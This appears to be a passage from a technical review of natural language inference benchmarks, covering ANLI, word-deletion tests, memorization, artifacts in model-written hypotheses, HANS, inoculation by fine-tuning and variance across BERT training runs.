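The scores in the ANLI paper support the first part of the objection. After training on the same data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16.4 points on round 1, which was written to fool BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, which were written to fool RoBERTa, its lead was less than one point. RoBERTa also beat XLNet on SNLI, MNLI and round 1, but scored lower than XLNet on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues concluded from this that the three models have different weaknesses. The results for OLMo 3 32B also fit the objection, since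 it was level with RoBERTa on round 1 and about 12 points ahead on the later rounds, though a larger model might also gain more on harder items.

One reply to the objection is that ANLI doesn't depend on a single model. Its rounds used BERT and then several versions of RoBERTa, and Nie and colleagues suggested using a more varied group in future. BERT scored below chance on rounds 2 and 3, which shows that it shared many of RoBERTa's errors. This is a fair point, but the models used were all closely related, and RoBERTa's score of 47.6% on round 1 shows that it avoided nearly half of BERT's errors.

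The other reply draws on *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), for which a linguist examined all 3,200 development items and marked the kinds of reasoning needed to reach each label. An item could have more than one mark.

| Share of development items (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
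| Basic inferences, such as negation, comparison and word relations | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Working out who or what a phrase refers to | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Word order, implied meanings and wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Plausibility and outside facts | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Labels the linguist thought were wrong | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

ANLI's items are varied and few of their labels seem to be wrong, so the test set is more than a list of one model's weaknesses. The researchers also expected the mix of items to change as the models improved. For example, BERT was bad with numbers, so workers used numbers to fool it. Once the next models had trained on those items, the researchers expected this trick to work less often and workers to try others.

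The figures fit this account only loosely. RoBERTa had trained on round 1 before workers wrote round 2, yet the share of items with numbers fell by only 2.3 points. Most of the fall came in round 3, when the researchers also added fiction, news and other texts that probably contain fewer dates than Wikipedia biographies. If the account is right, the objection is partly right too, because the contents of each round then depend on what one family of models found difficult.

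Bowman and Dahl's concern about unfair comparisons matters less for the models of 2026, since ANLI's examples weren't written to fool any of them. Comparing Qwen3.8 with GPT-4o on ANLI is therefore more reasonable than comparing RoBERTa with XLNet. Their concern about coverage still applies, because ANLI leaves out most of what BERT and RoBERTa could already do in 2019. Only a test that includes those easier items can show whether a model that learned NLI in some other way handles them too.

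## Deleting words to see which cues a model still uses

The tests described so far alter or select items so that a cue no longer gives the answer. In a deletion test, researchers instead remove words that a reader needs and measure the model's accuracy on what is left. If a model still labels many pairs correctly when all their nouns are gone, it must be relying heavily on the remaining words.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes an early version of this method, which deletes unimportant words from an input one at a time as long as the model's answer stays the same. Often only one or two words remained. The model was still as confident as before, but people were less accurate on the shortened inputs.

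In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) tagged every word in MNLI with its part of speech, then deleted all the words of one class, such as nouns, from both sentences of each pair. BERT, fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI, scored 83.7% on intact items and 69.8% without nouns. On the first round of ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a model, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7%. The researchers concluded that ANLI is the better test because fewer of its cues survive deletion.

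One of the pairs that BERT still labeled correctly after the nouns were deleted has the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". The label is contradiction, which a person could also guess, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were. The remaining words can therefore preserve part of the real inference as well as artifacts, and accuracy after deletion doesn't show how much the model relies on each.

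A model might also infer the deleted words. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* by hiding one noun in sentences from a paraphrase dataset and having RoBERTa predict it. RoBERTa was right 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, but only 14.7% when the other nouns were also missing. So it can restore some of the deleted content, but probably not most of it.

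A related test shuffles the words. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) found that 98.7% of MNLI items had at least one reordering for which a model still predicted the gold label. This figure is less damning than it sounds, because a model choosing among three labels can easily get at least one of many reorderings right by chance.

### Measuring from chance

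Points lost are a poor measure here because they don't show how close a model ends up to guessing. With nouns deleted, RoBERTa lost 12.9 points on ANLI's second round, slightly less than the 13.9 BERT lost on MNLI. But RoBERTa started at 48.9% and fell to 36.0%, which is barely better than guessing.

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the deletion tests on eight prompted language models and several fine-tuned ones. To compare models with different starting points, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

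$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{pert} - c}{s_{clean} - c}$$

Here $s_{clean}$ is accuracy on intact items, $s_{pert}$ is accuracy on altered items, and $c$ is chance accuracy, which is 33.3% with three labels. An $R$ of 100 means the model lost no accuracy, and an $R$ of 0 means its accuracy fell to chance. BERT's 2021 scores on MNLI give an $R$ of 72, and RoBERTa's scores on the second round of ANLI give an $R$ of 17.

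### Models that give one answer to nearly everything

Deleting words also changes how often a model gives each answer. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model, gave its most frequent answer to 63% of intact MNLI items and to 96% of items with the nouns deleted. A model that gives one answer to 96% of a balanced test set will score close to chance, even if its probabilities still partly distinguish the items.

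The correction is to compare each answer's score with that answer's own average. If $z_{ik}$ is the log-probability that the model gives to answer $k$ on item $i$, and $\bar{z}_k$ is the average for that answer over all items altered in the same way, the corrected answer is

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_k \, (z_{ik} - \bar{z}_k)$$

Suppose "neutral" averages −0.1 and "contradiction" averages −3.0, and one item scores −0.3 for "neutral" and −1.5 for "contradiction". The model's ordinary answer is "neutral". Subtracting the averages gives −0.2 for "neutral" and +1.5 for "contradiction", so the corrected answer is "contradiction". The method does not use the gold labels.

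OLMo 3 32B shows the effect on a model with only a mild preference. Its corrected accuracy on MNLI is 90.8% on intact items and 73.3% without nouns, so

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{73.3 - 33.3}{90.8 - 33.3} \approx 70$$

Its uncorrected accuracies, 89.3% and 69.8%, give 65. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the correction matters far more, raising $R$ from 22 to 49.

The corrected figure measures how much information about the label remains in a model's probabilities, not how well the model would do in practice. A strong preference for "neutral" may be sensible when the sentences make no sense.

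### MNLI survives and ANLI doesn't

| | MNLI, intact (%) | MNLI without nouns ($R$) | ANLI without nouns ($R$) | MNLI without verbs ($R$) | ANLI without verbs ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 24 | 81 | 66 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 19 | 79 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 14 | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 29 | 74 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 26 | 71 | 64 |
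| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 25 | 64 | 58 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 25 | 66 | 56 |
| Mistral Large 3 (uncorrected) | 80.7 | 36 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 (uncorrected, reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 38 | 60 | 68 |

(The ANLI figures average its three rounds. The intact accuracies are uncorrected.)

Without nouns, the systems that answer directly kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Mistral's 36% may be much too low, because its provider doesn't return the answer scores needed for the correction. Size made little difference. Of the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, the larger kept only two points more on MNLI and five more on ANLI.

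The contrast is smaller for verbs. Shuffling single words left the four open models with 32% to 52% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and at most 18% on ANLI. Deleting numbers barely reduced performance on MNLI but removed about 30% of above-chance performance on ANLI, which makes sense because so many ANLI questions are about dates and ages.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI, but their figures for Mistral are 36 and 23, so Grok stands out less than their claim suggests. Grok's scores are also uncorrected and come from only 400 items per task, so chance could move its MNLI figure by a dozen points either way.

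If the departure is real, Grok may be reconstructing missing information. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models that were given only the answer choices to a question. The models used shallow patterns, but they also recalled facts and eliminated choices. Nobody seems to have done the same analysis for NLI items with the nouns removed.

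### Memorized items or surviving cues

Why does MNLI survive so well? MNLI has been public for years, so language models may have met its test items during training and still recognize them when words are missing. The other explanation is that the remaining words include cues to the label. The two explanations make different predictions:

| | If models memorized the items | If cues survive |
|---|---|---|
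| Items whose text occurs in the training data | Lose less | Lose about as much as others |
| Items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right | No special advantage | Lose less, unless the deletion removes the cue words |
| New items in MNLI's style | Lose the robustness seen on MNLI | Keep it |
| New items without the usual cues | Lose about as much as other new items | Lose more than new items in MNLI's style |

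The first explanation looks unnecessary, because RoBERTa is as robust on MNLI as any language model and learned the task from MNLI's training pairs, not the test items.

Researchers can search much of OLMo's training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the pre-training data of OLMo 2, since no index existed for OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found premises from 72% of the items in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but from only 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses were rare in both datasets (18 of 448 for MNLI). If having seen the text in training protected a model's accuracy against deletion, accuracy should have held up better on the first two rounds of ANLI than on MNLI, but it held up much worse.

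They also compared found and unfound items within each dataset. Four open models, four sets of items and five kinds of alteration gave 80 comparisons. Seven showed a difference whose 95% interval excluded zero, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The average difference was −0.8 points.

*Lost in Inference* reached a similar conclusion about intact items. The researchers trained two Llama-style models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training text, and marked test items that shared eight-word sequences with it. Large parts of MNLI and SNLI overlapped with the training text, but this barely inflated the scores. The researchers suspected that most of the overlap was in the premises, which came from public sources.

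Exact matching misses paraphrases, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, and paraphrases can inflate scores too. Indirect tests help little when a model's training data are secret. According to *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), methods for inferring whether a text was in the training data perform near chance once researchers control for differences between the texts being compared. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried two indirect tests, and neither distinguished MNLI from the other datasets. In one, Qwen3.8 had to fill in a missing word that appeared nowhere else in the item. It succeeded on 29% of MNLI items and 34% of items from ANLI's first round.

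A third explanation, between these two, is that a model trained on labeled MNLI pairs, as RoBERTa did, and learned their cues without memorizing any test item. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 5% of the data in a later stage of training came from FLAN, a collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. The original FLAN included MNLI. The developers filtered this stage for test data, but that would not necessarily remove training pairs written by the same workers as the test pairs. Training on these pairs would explain how a prompted model learned MNLI's cues, and the search of OLMo 2's pre-training text could not have detected it.

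### Easy items, hard items and function words

To test for cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MNLI into easy and hard items with a simple hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had. Removing nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. The difference was 10.2 points when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points when the premise was removed. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8 showed the same pattern, though Qwen's difference without nouns was only 2.0 points.

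Ignatev and colleagues had found something similar in RoBERTa on SNLI. When they replaced every premise with "Something is happening", the model was 23.3 points more accurate on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it did worse than random guessing.

The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, with easy items losing 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones. This deletion removes function words, including the negations that are MNLI's best-known cues, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat the reversal as a sign that the cues had gone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because easy items had more accuracy to lose. OLMo 3 32B started at 93.6% on easy items and 87.4% on hard ones, a lead of about six points. That lead grew to nearly 14 points when nouns were deleted and shrank to between two and four points when only nouns and verbs were kept.

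In their full results, the four open models kept 30% to 38% of their above-chance performance on MNLI when only nouns and verbs remained. Keeping the adverbs too, which in this tagging scheme include "not" and "never", raised that to between 49% and 59%. On ANLI, the adverbs added only one to five points, whereas adjectives helped on both datasets. "Not" contributes to a sentence's meaning as well as serving as a cue, but this is true in both datasets, so the difference fits the idea that MNLI's labels depend unusually heavily on a few small words.

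The hosted models, which run on their providers' servers, showed no clear effect of this kind on MNLI. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points *more* on easy items when the nouns were missing. DeepSeek showed the expected difference only when the premise was missing, and Mistral and Grok showed none. These models may use cues that the simple classifier misses, such as word overlap. Their training data are unknown, so they may also have memorized MNLI.

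### New items that no model has seen

The most direct test uses items that did not exist when the models were trained. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two models that were not among those tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for these premises in two styles. For the MNLI style, the writing models received MNLI's original instructions and some of its training pairs. For the cue-free style, their instructions prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

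Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only pairs on which everyone agreed with the intended label and nobody reported a problem. That left 168 MNLI-style pairs and 148 cue-free pairs. Another 52 came from sentences that Wikipedia editors had revised, for a total of 368.

| | MNLI style, intact (%) | Cue-free, intact (%) | MNLI style, no nouns ($R$) | Cue-free, no nouns ($R$) | MNLI style, only nouns and verbs ($R$) | Cue-free, only nouns and verbs ($R$) |
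|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

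With nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. They also kept at least as much on the MNLI-style items as on MNLI itself, although they could not have memorized any of the MNLI-style items. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the cue-free items than on the MNLI-style ones.

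With about 150 items in each style, a gap of up to roughly 16 points could be chance for a single model, so DeepSeek's four-point gap means little. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between eight separate experiments would be, because all the models answered the same items. A comparison within the MNLI-style items is more convincing. When nouns were deleted, accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on items that the MNLI hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others, and the difference was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models. Those seven include the hosted models and Grok, which had shown no such effect on MNLI.

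The two styles of hypothesis differ in more than their cues. Cue-free hypotheses are longer, so more of their content may survive when only nouns and verbs remain. A writer who can't use "not" to contradict a premise has to name a different place, person or thing, usually with a noun, so deleting nouns removes the contradiction. Some of the gap between the styles may therefore reflect which words carry the meaning in each style, even for a model that uses no artifacts.

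### Ability and habit

All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can draw inferences of this kind without the usual cues. The deletion results suggest that the same models also use cues when these are available and the more informative words are missing. On an intact MNLI item, the inference and the cue usually lead to the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

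Srikanth and Rudinger compared a model trained on data with shortcut cues to a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. If someone hides the information the task requires, the person has to cheat, but they may still do the task properly when given all of it. A deletion test hides this information, so it gives good evidence that cues exist and that models can use them, but weak evidence about how models label complete sentences.

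The scores of 93% to 98% come from fairly easy items. Most items had only one annotator, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the median time per item was 21 seconds. The volunteers' labels matched the intended ones on 85.6% of the generated items they labeled, and the researchers discarded the mismatches, which probably included many of the subtler inferences. Calling the items "cue-free" is also a slight exaggeration, because the MNLI hypothesis-only classifier still got 41.9% of them right, compared with 65.5% of the MNLI-style ones.

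### Answers from general knowledge

A model can also do well after text is deleted because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that pairs each question with passages of evidence. Without the evidence, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. Performance here means how well a model's scores separated the two answers. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better on recent questions than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably relied on biology they had already learned rather than on the wording of the questions.

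Something similar may be happening on ANLI. With the premise removed, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI and 26% on MNLI, and DeepSeek and Muse Glimmer also kept more on ANLI than on MNLI. These results are hard to explain if ANLI simply has fewer cues in its hypotheses, but many of those hypotheses concern real people, films and places, which large models may have learned about in training. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found that models were more likely to answer "entailment" when they classified the hypothesis as a known fact, even when the premise had been replaced with a random one.

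### Artifacts in hypotheses written by language models

Language models wrote most of the new items, and model-written text has its own patterns. Proebsting and Poliak collected hypotheses from three models. A simple classifier that saw only the ten most informative words labeled more than 60% of these hypotheses correctly, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Some of these words, such as "There" in GPT-4's entailments and "catch" in Llama's neutral hypotheses, came directly from the examples in the prompt.

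An earlier version of the work, by Proebsting and Poliak (2024), *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gives the accuracy of each classifier on every writer's hypotheses:

| Hypothesis-only BERT trained on (accuracy, %) | SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
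| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own. GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with the corresponding human ones, so it had not simply copied SNLI. It seems to have used the crowd workers' strategies more consistently than they did. For a premise about two women hiking, for instance, the crowd worker contradicted it by placing them in a living room, and GPT-4 by placing them in a swimming pool.

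The table also shows a weakness in how Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked their cue-free items. They used a classifier trained on MNLI, which can only find cues that also occur in MNLI. On hypotheses written by Llama 2, the SNLI-trained classifier scored 70%, while one trained on Llama 2's writing scored 91%. Llama 4 and GPT-5.5 may likewise have left cues that a classifier trained on MNLI would miss, and the 148 items are too few to train a new classifier on.

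Model-written text can be less predictable than this. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, built a Hebrew NLI dataset without having a language model invent hypotheses to fit a label. For some entailments, the model only turned an existing question and its answer into a statement. They then used rules to make contradictions by changing a name, a number or an adjective, and took neutral hypotheses from other documents on similar topics. Trained hypothesis-only classifiers scored 41% and 42%, compared with 47% and 58% on a Hebrew translation of MNLI. To get scores this low, they dropped six of their rules, including the one that negated verbs, because the resulting contradictions were too easy to recognize without the premise. Their contradictions therefore don't test whether a model understands a negated verb.

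## What a fall in accuracy does and does not show

ESIM scored 87.9% on SNLI's test set and 65.6% on BreakingNLI. The usual conclusion from such a fall is that models of this kind rely on shortcuts and can't make the inference. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The controlled set differs from the standard one only in lacking the cue.
2. A model that could make the inference would have kept its score.
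3. Another training run of the same model would give much the same result.
4. Later models fail in the same way.

Papers seldom argue for these separately, and any of them can be false.

### Other differences between two test sets

Accuracy also falls on test sets that were not designed to remove a cue. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI, MNLI or both, then tested them on other datasets. One was SICK, a mostly machine-built set of 9,840 pairs based on captions of photos and videos. Accuracy fell in all 30 comparisons, by 3.6 to 33.7 points, with an average fall of 24.9. ESIM, trained on SNLI, lost 28.8 points on MNLI and 33.7 on SICK, both more than it lost on BreakingNLI. A fall of 20 or 30 points therefore does not by itself show that a test has exposed a shortcut.

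These falls are not a pure measure of the cost of unfamiliar text, because a cue that works in SNLI may not work in SICK. They also include differences in difficulty. MNLI is harder than SNLI even for models trained on it, so some of the loss from SNLI to MNLI would occur anyway. We can remove that part by keeping the test set fixed and comparing each model with the same model trained on that dataset's own training pairs:

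| Points lost | SNLI to MNLI, as reported | SNLI to MNLI, test set fixed | MNLI to SNLI, as reported | MNLI to SNLI, test set fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 28.8 | 17.6 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| KIM | 26.9 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| BERT | 14.9 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 10.0 |

Models trained on MNLI seemed to transfer well to SNLI mainly because SNLI is easier. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that these models lost less accuracy than models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, and took this as a sign that training on several genres helps. But when models are compared on the same test set, the loss is slightly larger going from MNLI to SNLI, so their figures don't support that idea.

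Labelling conventions can also differ between datasets. One SICK premise is "A young child is running outside over the fallen leaves", and its hypothesis describes a young child lying down on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. BERT answered "contradiction", which is right if both sentences describe one event, as SNLI assumes. SICK's gold label is neutral, because there could be two children. Zhou and colleagues report SICK scores for eight models, from ESIM to large versions of RoBERTa and XLNet. The models' accuracy ranges from 77% to 90% on MNLI, but only from 55.6% to 57.8% on SICK. If the SICK items were just difficult, the better models should have done better on them, so a disagreement about labels is the more likely explanation.

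BreakingNLI follows SNLI's convention, but it differs from SNLI's test set in other ways, including its large majority of contradictions and its many uncommon words. Some items in any controlled set may also be harder or badly labelled. Human accuracy gives a rough correction for this, if people have labelled both sets:

$$\text{excess drop} = (m_{std} - m_{con}) - (h_{std} - h_{con})$$

Here $m$ is the model's accuracy and $h$ is human accuracy, on the standard and the controlled set. On BreakingNLI, ESIM's accuracy fell by 22.3 points while estimated human accuracy rose by 6.4, so ESIM's excess drop is 28.7 points.

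HANS gives the opposite result. Crowd workers scored 76% on it, and McCoy and colleagues note that workers from the same online market had scored 92% on MNLI, a drop of 16 points. BERT averaged 84.7% on MNLI and 62.3% on HANS in Zhou and colleagues' ten runs, a drop of 22.4 points. BERT's drop is only about six points larger than the workers', which would be weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence that BERT relies on word overlap is that its errors, unlike people's, were mostly on the non-entailed items.

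### Whether the training data taught the rule

Even if two test sets differ only in the cue, a model may fail on one of them because its training data never separated the cue from the correct rule. In MNLI, nearly every hypothesis made up of the premise's words is entailed, so predicting entailment whenever the words match fits the training data well. A model's failure on HANS shows that it learned this rule, but not that it was unable to learn the correct one.

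In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) tried to define when such a failure is the fault of the model rather than its training data. They treat a sentence as a tree in which each operation, such as negation, takes the values below it and passes a result upward. A training set is fair if it includes every operation applied to every value that operation can receive. A simple learner that memorizes these steps and combines them would then get every test item right.

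Their smallest example uses true and false ($T$ and $F$), the conditional $\Rightarrow$, negation $\neg$, and a symbol $\varepsilon$ that leaves a value unchanged. There are eight sentences of this form, and four are enough for training:

$$T \Rightarrow \varepsilon F \qquad T \Rightarrow \neg F \qquad F \Rightarrow \neg T \qquad F \Rightarrow \varepsilon T$$

The training data does not include $T \Rightarrow \neg T$, but the learner can work out that it is false. The third sentence shows that $\neg T$ is false, and the first shows that $T \Rightarrow F$ is false. If no training sentence had contained $\neg T$, the learner could not have worked out from the data what negation does to a true statement, and we could conclude little about the learner from a wrong answer.

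Geiger and colleagues then built an artificial NLI dataset that is fair in this sense. Its sentences combine "every", "some", "no" and "not every" with negation. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". Four standard types of model scored between 47% and 54% on new combinations, although one of them, a recurrent network, had reached 98% on its training data. Two models designed for the task, which combine the premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase in a single tree, scored 80% and 90%.

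So a model can fail even when its training data are sufficient, and here the model is at fault. But the standard for sufficient data is demanding, because the data had to label the relation between each pair of corresponding phrases as well as the whole sentence pair. All the models failed without those extra labels. SNLI and MNLI label only whole pairs, so this method cannot show that a test is fair to a model trained on them. The artificial words also ruled out pre-training, which has since accounted for much of the improvement on such tests. BERT, for example, passed BreakingNLI even though its NLI training data alone seem inadequate for that test.

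### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A more practical approach is to give the model a few examples of what it failed on and see whether it recovers. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models already trained on MNLI and trained them further on up to 1,000 items from one of Naik and colleagues' stress tests. They then measured accuracy on both MNLI and the rest of the stress test. There are three main outcomes:

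| After the extra training | What Liu and colleagues infer | Stress tests with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and MNLI accuracy holds | The original training data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
| The gap remains and MNLI accuracy holds | The model has a weakness that a few examples can't repair | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| MNLI accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their labels or artifacts | Numerical reasoning |

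On the word overlap and negation tests, which add a tautology to the hypothesis, extra training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap. Extra training barely helped with spelling errors, even for a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter. ESIM's gap on length mismatch also remained. Liu and colleagues call this outcome a "fundamental weakness", which seems too strong for a gap that was only 2.5 points to begin with.

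The numerical test is the most instructive. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and Decomposable Attention did so with 750, but both became substantially less accurate on MNLI. Nobody learns arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, so Liu and colleagues looked for an easier way to pass. They found that three rules, applied in order, label most of the 7,596 items correctly:

| Rule | Items it applies to | Correct |
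|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Otherwise, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |

Together the rules label 6,233 items correctly, or 82%, without using any of the numbers in the items, so the test introduced a new shortcut even though it was meant to expose them. The original fall in accuracy was real, but a later rise would be poor evidence that a model can reason about quantities.

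Recovery on the word overlap and negation tests may show only that a model has learned to ignore one tautology. Inoculation shows how easily a model can adapt to a particular test set. To find out whether it has learned something more general, we have to test it on items unlike the extra training examples.

The method also reveals little when one label dominates the test set. Every item in Naik and colleagues' antonym test is a contradiction, so a model could learn from the extra examples to give that answer every time. It would then score 100% on the antonym test and about 33% on MNLI. This would look like a conflict between the datasets but would reveal nothing about antonyms. Liu and colleagues left the antonym test out of their main experiments. BreakingNLI would have nearly the same problem, because a model that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4% on it. One could instead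 train on equal numbers of BreakingNLI's contradictions and entailments, and keep the word pairs used for training out of the test.

### A better test of what BERT already knew

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) reports a version of this experiment that tests for a more general effect. McCoy and colleagues had suspected that BERT represents enough grammar to do well on HANS, but that training on MNLI does little to make it use that information. If so, training on a few examples of one construction should improve its accuracy on others.

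"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" created new training pairs by swapping the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. For example, it paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair neutral. The paper added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs and trained BERT several times on each mixture.

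| Accuracy on non-entailed HANS items (%) | MNLI only | With 1,215 swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap items | 28 | 73 |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager") | 41 | 89 |
| Misleading object ("The managers heard the secretary resigned" / "The managers heard the secretary") | 2 | 50 |

With 405 added pairs, BERT already classified every HANS item with a swapped subject and object correctly. Accuracy on relative clauses also rose from 33% to 83% in these experiments, though no added pair was designed to teach them. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. BERT lost accuracy on entailed overlap items, but the best model was about as accurate on those as on the non-entailed ones. If the model had only become more likely to reject entailment, it would have lost as much accuracy on entailed items as it gained on non-entailed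 ones.

This is good evidence that BERT already had much of the grammatical information. Passive sentences were an exception. BERT got only 13% of the non-entailed ones right after training on the swaps, and 1% after training on passives made from MNLI. It did learn them, with far more help, when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items made from the HANS templates. Saying that a model has or lacks an ability is therefore too coarse. It's more useful to say how much training, and what kind, the model needs to give the right answers.

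### A hundred runs of one model

A single reported score for BERT usually comes from one set of trained weights. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pre-trained weights, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

| Range over 100 runs (%) | Lowest | Highest |
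|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap items | 6 | 54 |
| HANS, swapped subject and object | 0 | 66.2 |

The BERT runs score about the same on MNLI but can differ widely on HANS. Depending on the run, a researcher who had only one could have reported that BERT never detects when subject and object are swapped, or that it usually does. This is probably because many different sets of weights fit MNLI equally well, and nothing in MNLI's training data favors the ones that handle word order correctly.

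HANS has six groups of items, one for each combination of heuristic and label, and the results were reasonably consistent across runs in the other five. BERT's failures on the subsequence and constituent items are therefore typical of BERT trained on MNLI, not the result of an unlucky run. Chien and Kalita's BERT scored 73% on swapped subjects and objects, which is above the highest of the 100 runs, so training settings as well as luck may have contributed to the difference from the 0% in the original HANS paper.

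This variation is hard to see in overall scores. The non-entailed overlap items are a sixth of HANS, so even a swing of 48 points on them changes the overall score by only eight. In Zhou and colleagues' ten runs, BERT's overall HANS score had a standard deviation of just 1.5 points. Scores on the numerical stress test varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points for BERT and 5.3 for the large RoBERTa. Scores also depend on when training stops. When Zhou and colleagues used part of the numerical test, instead of MNLI accuracy, to choose among versions of BERT saved during training, the average score on the rest of the test rose from 41% to 48%.

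If one run has standard deviation $s$, and two models vary equally, the difference between their averages over $n$ runs has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

For BERT on the numerical test, the standard error of the difference between two mean accuracies is 5.3 points with one run each and 1.7 with ten runs each. Two single runs could therefore differ by ten points by chance. The variation between runs also depends on the test set. *ConjNLI* (2020), which tests sentences with conjunctions, reports a standard deviation of only 0.6 points for RoBERTa over ten runs and attributes this to the variety of its sentences.

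Outside researchers cannot retrain a large prompted model 100 times, so a published score for such a model comes from a single training run. They can at least vary the prompt.

### Old failures and new models

A failure can also be real but out of date. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), by the lead creator of SNLI, warns that researchers often cite the failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. Its main example is a 2017 test that added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading comprehension dataset. Systems were graded by F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer. The best 2017 system it lists scored 39 on the harder version, and by 2019 XLNet scored 69, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a limitation of neural networks in general.

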